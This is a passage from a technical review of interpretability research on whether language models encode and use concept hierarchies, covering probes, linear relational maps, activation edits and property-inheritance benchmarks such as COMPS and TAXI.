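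But a simpler explanation is that the probe could be measuring position in the written answer. On a shortest path, the number of links between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the list. In the path 6, 0, 5, 3, 1, nodes 6 and 3 are three links apart and also three places apart. A probe that only measures position would therefore be right about every such path, in trees of any size, without providing any information about depth. Shuffling the nodes doesn't control for this, because it also removes the relationship between distance and position. Paths that turn back are more informative because the two measures can differ. The route from 6 to 2 and on to 4 is 6, 0, 2, 0, 5, 3, 4, where the second 0 is three places from 6 but only one link away. Half of the problems had three nodes to visit, so the data could support a separate test on such cases, but *H-Probes* doesn't report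 one.

The pattern also differed outside this task. On questions about common ancestors and leaves in other trees, the correlation was 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance. For chains of reasoning about school mathematics, where another language model judged which steps depended on which, the correlations for the same 14-billion-parameter model were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers deleted them from the activations and had it answer again. On tree problems it had solved before, accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the same number of main directions of variation in its reasoning text. On the mathematics problems, deleting the distance directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. The random control is weak because the probe's directions come from the ten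 that account for about 90% of the variation, while six random directions out of 5,120 account for about 0.1% on average. Random directions from within those ten would be a fairer comparison.

Even with better controls, these experiments would test a different ability from storing a taxonomy. In them, the model can read the tree from the prompt, needs it for only one answer and has at most a few dozen nodes to place. To store a taxonomy, it has to know that an owl is a bird, along with thousands of similar facts, before it sees any prompt. A comparable intervention for stored taxonomies would delete the directions that Orhan and colleagues found and check whether the model still answers questions about owls and birds correctly. They measured the activations without changing them, and they say their conclusions concern what models represent rather than how they use it.

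## Can parent concepts be read off and changed in the middle layers?

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues read single links, such as the one from Osaka to Japan, from a model's activations. They also edited the activations to see whether the model's answers changed. The model had to process the edited activations before answering, unlike in Park and colleagues' test, which used the final layer's fixed vectors.

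### Maps from child to parent

The method builds on an idea from research on word vectors. In 2014, Fu and colleagues learned a matrix and a shift that together turn a hyponym's vector into something close to its hypernym's vector. They were the first to find hypernyms this way, according to *Negative Sampling Improves Hypernymy Extraction Based on Projection Learning* (2017). A shift alone can't do this well, because adding the same shift to the different vectors for *owl* and *robin* gives two different points, although both should end at *bird*. A matrix can shrink the directions in which the two differ.

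Fu and colleagues fitted their map to known pairs. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, instead derived a map from the model's own computation. Suppose a model reads "Osaka is part of" and predicts *Japan*. If we change the activation at *Osaka* very slightly, the later activation that produces the answer changes slightly too. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of coordinates. It gives a matrix *W* and a shift *b* that approximate the model's computation for a child's activation *s*:

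$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

Hernandez and colleagues averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples of the same relation. Each example supplies a complete matrix, so eight can be enough even though the matrix has millions of entries. Ordinary regression on eight examples reproduced the model's answers less often than averaging did. The averaged approximation matched the model on most subjects for only 48% of the 47 relations they tested.

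Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the map so that it goes from the answer to the subject, which gives a direction for each possible answer. They also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, so that answers could be several tokens long. Sakata and colleagues apply this method to hierarchies, with a separate map for each domain and depth. For example, Osaka–Japan and Cairo–Egypt use the same map, Japan–Eastern Asia uses a second, and Babe Ruth–baseball player uses a third.

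### The direction for Japan

To get the direction for *Japan*, we start from the activation *o* of the parent's name at a later layer and calculate

$$\tilde v_{\text{Japan}}=\operatorname{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(o-b)\big]$$

The mean is over examples whose parent is Japan, and the last step scales the result to length 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the child's activation comes from layer 12 of 32 and the parent's from layer 21.

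*W*† is a low-rank inverse, which keeps only the directions that affect the answer most. To see why this helps, suppose *W* multiplies three coordinates by 2, 1 and 0.01, *b* is zero, and the parents' activations are (2, 1, 0.05) for *Japan* and (2, −1, −0.05) for *India*. The activation for *Osaka* is (1.2, 0.8, −3).

| | Full inverse | Dot product with *Osaka* | Inverse of rank 2 | Dot product with *Osaka* |
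|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Japan* | (1, 1, 5) | −2.50 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| *India* | (1, −1, −5) | 2.96 | (1, −1, 0) | 0.28 |

The method scales directions to length 1 and assigns a child to the parent with the highest dot product. The third coordinate hardly affects the model's answer, but the full inverse multiplies it by 100, so the method assigns Osaka to India. The rank-2 inverse drops this coordinate, and the method then assigns Osaka correctly.

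To change the answer from *Japan* to *India*, Sakata and colleagues subtract the *Japan* direction from the activation at *Osaka* and add the *India* direction. They scale the change to a fixed fraction β of the activation's length. In the example, β = 0.3 moves *Osaka* to (1.2, −0.61, −3), where its dot product is now higher with *India* (1.28) than with *Japan* (0.42).

Chanin and colleagues make this change at every layer because, they explain, the model could otherwise still use the unedited activations from layers before the edit. So although the method finds its directions in the middle layers, the edits don't show that the model uses them there.

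The criterion for a successful edit is fairly lenient, requiring only that the new parent become more probable than the old one. If *Japan* fell from 60% to 1% and *India* rose from 0.1% to 2%, the edit would count as a success even though the model would almost certainly answer something else. Hernandez and colleagues instead required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

### Five domains and four models

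The data cover locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. Every node has one parent, and the trees have three or four levels below the root. The largest tree has 27,971 places at its lowest level. For persons and organizations, the researchers had GPT-5 propose names and kept those with an entry in Wikidata, a public database.

Each of the four models was scored only on the links it got right in multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed more than half of the most specific research topics. The scores therefore describe how a model encodes links it has learned and don't measure how much of a hierarchy it has learned.

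They also split each tree just below the root. For locations, they fitted the maps to Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This is close to testing on whole held-out subtrees, which Orhan and colleagues did not do for their distance probe. Computing the direction for *Japan* still requires the model's activation for *Japan*, but the map was fitted only to other continents.

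These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over depths. "Reading" is the share of children assigned to the right parent, and "editing" is the share of edits that succeeded.

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, average of children | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Reading, linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
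| Reading, inverted map | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Editing, average of children | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Editing, linear classifier | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Editing, inverted map | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The inverted map does best in every case. Its lead over the classifier, a support vector machine, is convincing for reading off parent concepts because the classifier had the advantage of training on part of the test data. The researchers allowed this because the classifier can't choose a parent that is missing from its training data.

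The other baseline uses the average activation of a parent's children as its direction, and it may be weaker than necessary. Averages for different parents contain whatever all the activations have in common, so they can be nearly parallel. If two averages of length 1 have a cosine of 0.95, the difference between them is less than a quarter as long as the difference between perpendicular directions, so the same β would produce a much smaller edit. Subtracting the overall average first would make this baseline fairer.

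Differences between domains are also hard to interpret, because random guessing would do better on organizations than on locations. After the filtering for Llama 3.1 8B, organizations had 6 categories at the top level and 18 at the next, whereas locations had 168 countries.

Some individual edits to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, changing the city of Silvassa's country from India to Japan and Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer. But LeBron James's sport remained basketball after an edit meant to change it to tennis.

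### Why Qwen3 14B was hard to edit

Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, had the biggest gap between reading and editing. On organisms that all four models knew, the method read 80% of parents correctly in Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of its edits succeeded. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the figures were 90% and 65%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may not encode the information behind its answers linearly.

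Their own results with another prompt make this explanation doubtful. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt, with an instruction to pick the best higher-level label and five solved examples. In another test, the prompt was just five statements such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" and an unfinished sixth. The table shows the share of successful edits in Qwen3 14B:

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
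|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, inverted map | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice, average of children | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Plain statements, inverted map | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Plain statements, average of children | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Linear edits work much better on the same model with plain statements than with multiple-choice prompts. For locations and organisms, the simple average beats the inverted map under both prompts, so the map doesn't always find the best direction for changing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B was also easier to edit with plain statements, with success rates of 0.57 to 0.92. Edits may work less well with multiple-choice prompts because the model can compare the child with the listed options in ways that the edit doesn't affect.

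The Jacobian may also be a poor way to estimate the map. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call it a crude approximation. They instead fit a linear readout directly to the probabilities of the model's answers and found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. Their results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. They tested sentence properties such as tense and truthfulness, not hierarchies, but their findings are a reason not to treat a failed map as evidence that a model has no linear encoding.

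Both prompts used by Sakata and colleagues also contain solved examples before the child's name, so the model can already infer that the task requires the parent when it reaches *Osaka*. The results therefore don't show whether the activation would contain *Japan* as clearly if *Osaka* appeared in an ordinary story.

### What 150 to 250 dimensions means

Scores were highest when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues chose settings from 128 to 256 for the four models, or 4% to 5% of the numbers in an activation. They conclude that hierarchical information is concentrated in a relatively small subspace.

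But this range isn't specific to hierarchies. Chanin and colleagues kept 192 dimensions for a collection of ordinary relations, such as which country a city is in. The best rank depends on how many directions we can keep before the unreliable ones, like the third coordinate in the example, do more harm than good. It doesn't measure how many dimensions a hierarchy occupies. The directions for 18 kinds of organization span at most 18 dimensions, whatever the rank of the inverse.

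### Reading transfers between domains but editing doesn't

Sakata and colleagues also fitted a map to one domain and tested it on another, for example using the map for persons to identify the parent concepts of places. In Llama 3.1 8B, reading accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains. Editing worked best within a domain and much less well across domains, and it almost never succeeded for some pairs. The maps' directions also overlapped less between domains than within them.

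A parent concept can be readable from directions that the model doesn't use for its answer. Suppose one coordinate at *Osaka* determines whether the model answers *Japan*, while another only helps it predict Japanese names nearby. Both separate Japanese cities from Indian ones, so the parent can be read from either, but changing the second wouldn't change the answer. A map from another domain might preserve many directions like the second but miss those that determine the answer. High reading accuracy, including that of the distance probes, is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a hierarchy.

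Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, offer another possible reason for the transfer. They applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps worked on relations they had not been fitted to, usually because the relations shared a broad property. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation and of a university degree were largely interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract properties like "country of" or "gender of" rather than specific relations.

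This may explain transfer between similar relations, but persons and locations share few obvious properties. Reading off parents may transfer between them because it is an easier task. Christ and colleagues' maps had to produce the answer from the whole vocabulary, whereas Sakata and colleagues supply the activation of every candidate parent and only look for the best match. *Osaka* may match *Japan* because their activations are already similar before mapping. Comparing the activations directly, without any map, would show how much the map contributes.

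### Comparing shapes with persistent homology

Editing seems to depend on directions specific to each domain, but Sakata and colleagues argue that concepts are arranged similarly in each domain. When they plotted the concept vectors in two dimensions, the vectors clustered by subtree, such as Africa and Asia. Within a subtree, the main directions of variation often separated concepts by their depth in the hierarchy.

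The method alone could produce the separation by depth, because vectors at different depths pass through different inverted maps, each with its own *W* and *b*. Fitting one map to all the depths would remove this effect.

Comparing domains numerically calls for a measure that doesn't require matching individual concepts, because *mammal*, for example, has no counterpart among locations. The comparison therefore uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method starts with a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, the groups they belong to merge. Sometimes a ring of balls closes around an empty space, which later fills up. Persistent homology records the radii at which each group or empty space appears and disappears.

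For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the first two merge at radius 0.5, as do the last two, and the two pairs merge at radius 1. The corners of a square with sides of 1 all merge at radius 0.5 and form a ring, which fills up at 0.71. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two records of these radii is the smallest total change in the radii that turns one into the other. Moving the fourth point on the line from 4 to 5 changes the merging radii from 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to 0.5, 1 and 1, so the distance is 0.5.

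For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text. The ordinary text came from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the researchers processed only the points for hierarchical domains. Those points are concept vectors, which they averaged, passed through a low-rank inverse and scaled to length 1. The points for ordinary text are the unprocessed activations of random nouns. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, while unprocessed activations have no such limit, so the balls around the two sets of points may merge at very different radii whatever the words mean. A fairer baseline would apply the same procedure to a relation that isn't hierarchical, such as which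 instrument a musician plays, or to made-up categories.

Even with a better baseline, similar records could come from different trees. Points at 0, 1, 2 and 4 have the same merging radii as points at 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the distance between their records is 0. But the first set has three points together and one apart, while the second has two pairs. Like Gromov's delta, the record doesn't depend on which point belongs to which concept. Two domains could also have the same arrangement because their category systems are similar, even if the model doesn't use a shared mechanism for them.

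### Hierarchy or strong association?

Only some of these links are is-a relations between concepts. Osaka is linked to Japan as a part to a whole, and Babe Ruth is linked to baseball player as an individual to a category. The organisms are the closest to WordNet's taxonomy, because Sakata and colleagues took them from Park and colleagues' data and rearranged them by biological classification.

The parents could also be easy to read because they are among the first things the model associates with a name. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested how far this explains why linear maps work in general. They calculated average derivatives for a prompt that doesn't specify a relation, "{} is known for", with a name in the gap, and measured how highly the result ranked the model's answer to a question about a specific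 relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often a linear map for the relation matched the model's answer. The maps matched 87.5% of the model's answers about a country's capital but only 7.5% about a person's father.

Babe Ruth is known for baseball, so a map might recover *baseball player* from the activation even if the model doesn't encode a hierarchy. A useful comparison would be an equally prominent fact that isn't a category, such as the team he played for. Rohweder and colleagues also found that some relations with few possible answers, such as the continent of a landmark, did better than their score predicted. The top levels of a hierarchy have few categories, so they could look easier to read than they are.

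The method also reads each link separately, and the results are sometimes inconsistent. For the Chinese city of Leping, it gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. For *dolphin*, it correctly gave *Cetacea*, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed that group under *fish*. These may be errors of the method rather than of the model. But accurate links at each level don't show that the model connects the levels. A stronger test would change Osaka's country to India in the model and then check its region. If the levels are connected, the region should change from Eastern Asia to Southern Asia without a separate edit.

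## Do models use the hierarchy when they extend properties from kinds to members?

A taxonomy is useful because what is true of a kind is usually true of its members. Someone who learns that birds have a particular hormone can infer that owls have it too. Psychologists call this property inheritance. A language model that made this inference through the link from *owl* to *bird* would be using its hierarchy as well as encoding it, but a model can also reach the right answer without the hierarchy.

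### Stored links or similarity

In 1969, the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory arranges categories in a network, with broad ones above narrow ones. *Hierarchical Network Model of Semantic Memory* (2014), a short summary of the theory, explains its principle of "cognitive economy", which is that memory stores each fact only once, at the highest level where it applies. Breathing is therefore stored with *animal* rather than *bird*, and to work out whether an owl breathes, a person must go from *owl* to *bird* to *animal*. The theory predicts that people answer more slowly when a fact is stored higher up, and Collins and Quillian's timing experiments supported this. But the theory doesn't explain why people are slower to confirm that an ostrich is a bird than that a robin is.

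*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes experiments by Steven Sloman from 1998. People were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people might judge how similar the two categories are instead of using a stored taxonomy.

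A language model might also just remember a sentence about owls breathing. Experimenters can rule this out by inventing a property, such as being "daxable", that no training text attributes to owls.

Robins and penguins alone can't decide between similarity and membership. "Birds are daxable" is a general statement like "birds fly", which allows exceptions. Someone who relied entirely on a taxonomy might still be less sure about penguins, because unusual members are more often the exceptions. A non-member that resembles birds is more informative. Rodriguez and colleagues use a similarity measure based on people's judgments of which of three things is the odd one out. On this measure, *eagle* scores 0.95 with *bird*, *bee* scores 0.92 and *penguin* only 0.82. The explanations therefore make different predictions:

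| If birds are daxable, is it daxable? | Eagle | Penguin | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts about each animal | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Similarity to birds | very likely | less likely | very likely |
| Membership in *bird* | yes | yes, perhaps with less confidence | no |

However, the similarities a model encodes may differ from those people perceive. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine between the vectors for a member and its category, such as *robin* and *bird*. The correlations were modest at best, and the fixed vectors of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models did worse than word2vec. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models find "X is a type of Y" more probable for examples that people name readily. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, was almost 20% more accurate when two examples differed greatly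 in how readily people name them than when they differed little. A model whose answers don't follow human typicality could therefore still rely on similarity, but rank birds differently from people.

### Invented animals in COMPS

Early tests of inheritance used real properties and invented animals. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) contains 49,280 pairs of sentences built from 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. Each pair attributes a property to one concept that has it and one that doesn't. If the property is having stripes, the right concept might be *zebra* and the wrong one *horse* (close in WordNet), *deer* (many shared properties), *giraffe* (similar contexts in text) or a random choice such as *bat*. A model is correct if it gives the property a higher probability after the right concept, so guessing scores 50%.

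A harder version adds an invented animal. One text calls a wug a zebra, the other calls it a horse, and both conclude that the wug has stripes. The hardest version puts both animals in both texts: a wug is a zebra and a dax is a horse. Only the conclusion differs, with stripes for the wug in one text and for the dax in the other. A model can no longer succeed just by associating the word *zebra* with stripes. These are the average scores of 22 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters:

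| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known animals | 67.1% |
| One invented animal | 68.9% |
| Distracting animal before the right one | 59.2% |
| Distracting animal between the right one and the conclusion | 47.2% |

Part of the apparent inheritance in the second row is luck or association. When models had wrongly preferred the horse to the zebra for a property, they still chose correctly for the wug 41% of the time, even though they lacked the knowledge about zebras needed to infer those answers. Even on known concepts, the best model, GPT-J, chose correctly against all four kinds of wrong concept only 53% of the time.

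Distraction also hurt the large models most. With the distracting animal in between, GPT-J scored 26 points below chance, so it usually gave the property to whichever animal came last. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also fell below chance in a smaller test. But this is mainly a failure to keep track of which name goes with which animal, and a model with a perfect taxonomy of real animals could make the same mistake.

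Models did much better after seeing a few solved examples. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave 12 models up to six examples whose animals, properties and invented names differed from those in the test. On the hardest version, models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) started near chance, but improved with more examples until they did about as well as on known animals.

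The results still depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt ended with a question about which of the two animals had a flat tail, four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, tended to pick the animal in whichever position had been correct in the examples. Instruction-tuned models were above chance with both wordings, but one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favored the first animal even when the second had been correct in every example.

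*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the test of known concepts to 17 languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct easily recognized that a toaster, not a wren, is used for heating food. It did markedly worse when the alternative was a coffee maker or a refrigerator, and it also did worse in languages such as Hungarian than in English. The XCOMPS sentences contain no invented members, so they test stored knowledge rather than inheritance. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) still uses COMPS, including the invented animals, to evaluate models trained on little text. All these models are far weaker than today's leading systems, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

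### Membership and similarity in the same answers

Rodriguez and colleagues tested real categories with an invented property. A typical question was "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Their 4,032 pairs of nouns drew on 44 broad categories and 1,281 narrower ones. Half the pairs matched a kind with one of its members. The rest were false pairs, including near misses such as *bird* and *bee* and unrelated pairs such as *bird* and *cabinet*.

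They measured similarity in two ways, by the odd-one-out judgments and by vectors for word senses. Each measure produced its own set of false pairs. The table shows how often four instruction-tuned models answered according to membership, and how strongly their probability of answering "yes" correlated with similarity:

| | Word senses: answers match membership | Word senses: correlation with similarity | Odd-one-out: answers match membership | Odd-one-out: correlation with similarity |
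|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 0.26 | 79% | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 0.42 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 0.37 | 79% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 0.34 | 85% | 0.65 |

The correlations overstate the effect of similarity. Eagles are more similar to birds than cabinets are, so a model that answered by membership alone would also show a positive correlation. Even among members alone or non-members alone, the models were more inclined to answer "yes" when the similarity was high. But the average probability of "yes" was mostly above 50% for members, even dissimilar ones, and rarely so for non-members. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which leaned towards "yes" for non-members that people judge similar to the category.

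The models' answers also depended on the property. When the premise was about one invented property and the question about another, the models answered "no" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they weren't just answering "yes" whenever two nouns seemed related.

Membership therefore had a large effect of its own, and similarity changed how confident the answers were. People may follow the same pattern, but Sloman's experiments didn't include non-members such as bats, so they couldn't show whether people stop extending a property at the category's boundary.

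### Looking for the inference inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for a subspace, a limited set of directions in the activations, that controls the answer. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations and tests it by swapping part of one run into another:

1. Run the model on a false pair, such as *bird* and *cabinet*.
2. Run it on a true pair, such as *toy* and *doll*.
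3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activation's component in the chosen subspace with the one from the second run. The answer should change from "no" to "yes".

A subspace that represented only the second noun would fail this test, because a doll isn't a bird either. Success suggests that the subspace represents something closer to whether the second noun belongs under the first.

The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B. At the best locations in the four models, the swaps had the expected effect 80% to 90% of the time. As a control, the researchers trained the method to produce the unrelated words *chart* and *view* instead of "yes" and "no". The method did worse at this, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

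Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same subspaces on dissimilar members and similar non-members. The success rate fell from 86–90% to 81–85% for the word-sense pairs, and from 80–85% to 63–67% for the odd-one-out pairs. They conclude that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are entangled.

But the models' mistakes could explain most of the larger drop. On the odd-one-out pairs, their answers matched membership 79% to 85% of the time. If the awkward cases make up half of the pairs and contain all the errors, the models are right on only 58% to 70% of them. A subspace that perfectly encoded a model's answers would encode the wrong ones too, so it would score in about the same range. The experiment shows that the answer depends on both membership and similarity, but not whether the model works out the two separately before combining them.

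In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for a kind of bird contains the vector for *bird*, which might make it impossible to cleanly separate the use of category membership from typicality effects. Suppose a model learns "birds are daxable" by linking the property to the *bird* vector. Any activation with a large component along that vector then inherits the property, without a separate step from the kind to its parent category. In the exact theory, all birds have the same component and inherit equally, but the components vary in a real model, so eagles might inherit the property more strongly than penguins. Such a model would show typicality effects even though it used a representation of category membership.

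### Nested features for class, order and family

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that act together in Gemma 2 2B. They applied a sparse autoencoder to each layer and linked features in neighboring layers if their activity rose and fell together across the tokens of a prompt. They kept only features active on at most 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining links formed separate groups, some of which corresponded to a recognizable concept.

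For countries, manipulating these groups clearly changed the model's answers. When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for China and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Such swaps between countries succeeded 96% of the time on average.

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues applied the method to the class, order and family (biological ranks from broad to narrow) of 26 animals. For each animal, the features behind the class answer were generally a subset of those behind the order answer, and those were generally a subset of the features behind the family answer. They then clustered the animals by how many features their family answers shared. The clusters matched the classes very accurately but had notable errors for orders and families.

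The nesting resembles a geometry in which each narrower concept adds something to a broader one. But a question about an animal's family may need more features just because it is harder. A good control would be a series of increasingly difficult questions whose answers don't form a hierarchy, such as an animal's number of legs, its habitat and its Latin name. If the features for these questions were nested too, the nesting would be weak evidence that the model represents taxonomy.

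Clustering doesn't distinguish membership from similarity either, because similar animals should share features whether or not the model stores their categories. The appendix gives little evidence that the model uses the nested groups to reason. Gemma 2 2B couldn't do the task perfectly, and attempts to change its answers by manipulating the groups worked poorly.

### Moving a concept to a new parent

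Sobotka and colleagues also used their invented taxonomy to test inference. They taught the models a new property of one made-up entity, then measured the property's probability for that entity's closest relative, which had never appeared with it. For the relative, this property became more probable than properties taught for entities on other branches. The advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties that defined the categories.

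Larger models showed a smaller advantage when trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts faster and so rely less on shared categories. If so, a model could answer more questions about a taxonomy correctly while using it less.

However, this experiment tests inference between siblings rather than from a kind to its members. Similarity can also explain the result, because the categories were defined only by shared properties. Siblings shared six, entities one level further apart shared four, and the rest shared two. When the models were retrained with the same entities in new groups, they extended new properties according to those groups, though less strongly than models that had never learned the old groups. Similarity can explain this too, because the retraining also changed which entities were similar.

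To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change a concept's parent and then test properties it did not change directly. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) came close to this with Llama-2 7B in *TAXI*. After reclassifying a cobra as a dog, for example, they used multiple-choice questions to check whether the model also attributed barking to it.

They tried 976 such changes with each of three methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning, and another was ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights. The third left the model unchanged and added an instruction to the prompt to imagine the new classification. They scored properties that differ between the old and new categories separately from those that both categories share:

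| | Names the new category | Correct on differing properties | Correct on shared properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People given the instruction | not tested | 86% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always named the new category, but it didn't change the differing properties to match. With the other two methods, the properties matched the new category nearly half the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. The fine-tuning result is a reason for caution about Sakata and colleagues' edits, since they checked only the parent's name.

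Even that partial success doesn't require a hierarchy. The instruction contains the word *dog*, which makes barking more likely by association. ROME might make the model's representation of *cobra* more similar to its representations of dogs, which would also make barking more likely. Failure is also ambiguous, because an edit may change the word the model produces without changing the link it would use for inference.

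Combining a change of parent with an invented property would give a stronger test:

1. Train the model on statements that birds are daxable, without mentioning any particular kind of bird.
2. Reclassify *bee* as a bird, while keeping its similarity to individual birds in the model's activations as constant as possible.
3. In a separate copy of the model, make *bee* more similar to birds without reclassifying it, for example by training on statements that bees have feathers and beaks.
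4. Ask both copies whether bees are daxable, in a prompt that doesn't mention birds.

If the model uses category membership, the reclassified bee should inherit the property and the feathered one shouldn't. If it uses similarity, the opposite should happen. If it relies on stored facts about bees, neither change should have an effect, since bees aren't described as daxable anywhere in the training data. Removing *penguin* from the birds would test the same link in reverse. If the model uses category membership, penguins should lose the property even though they resemble birds as much as before.

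The second step may be hard. If the model represents membership as a component along a shared *bird* vector, adding that component to *bee* also makes *bee* more similar to every bird. Researchers could still test whether adding this component alone is enough for the model to extend the property to bees, and whether adding equally large components for individual attributes, such as feathers, works just as well.
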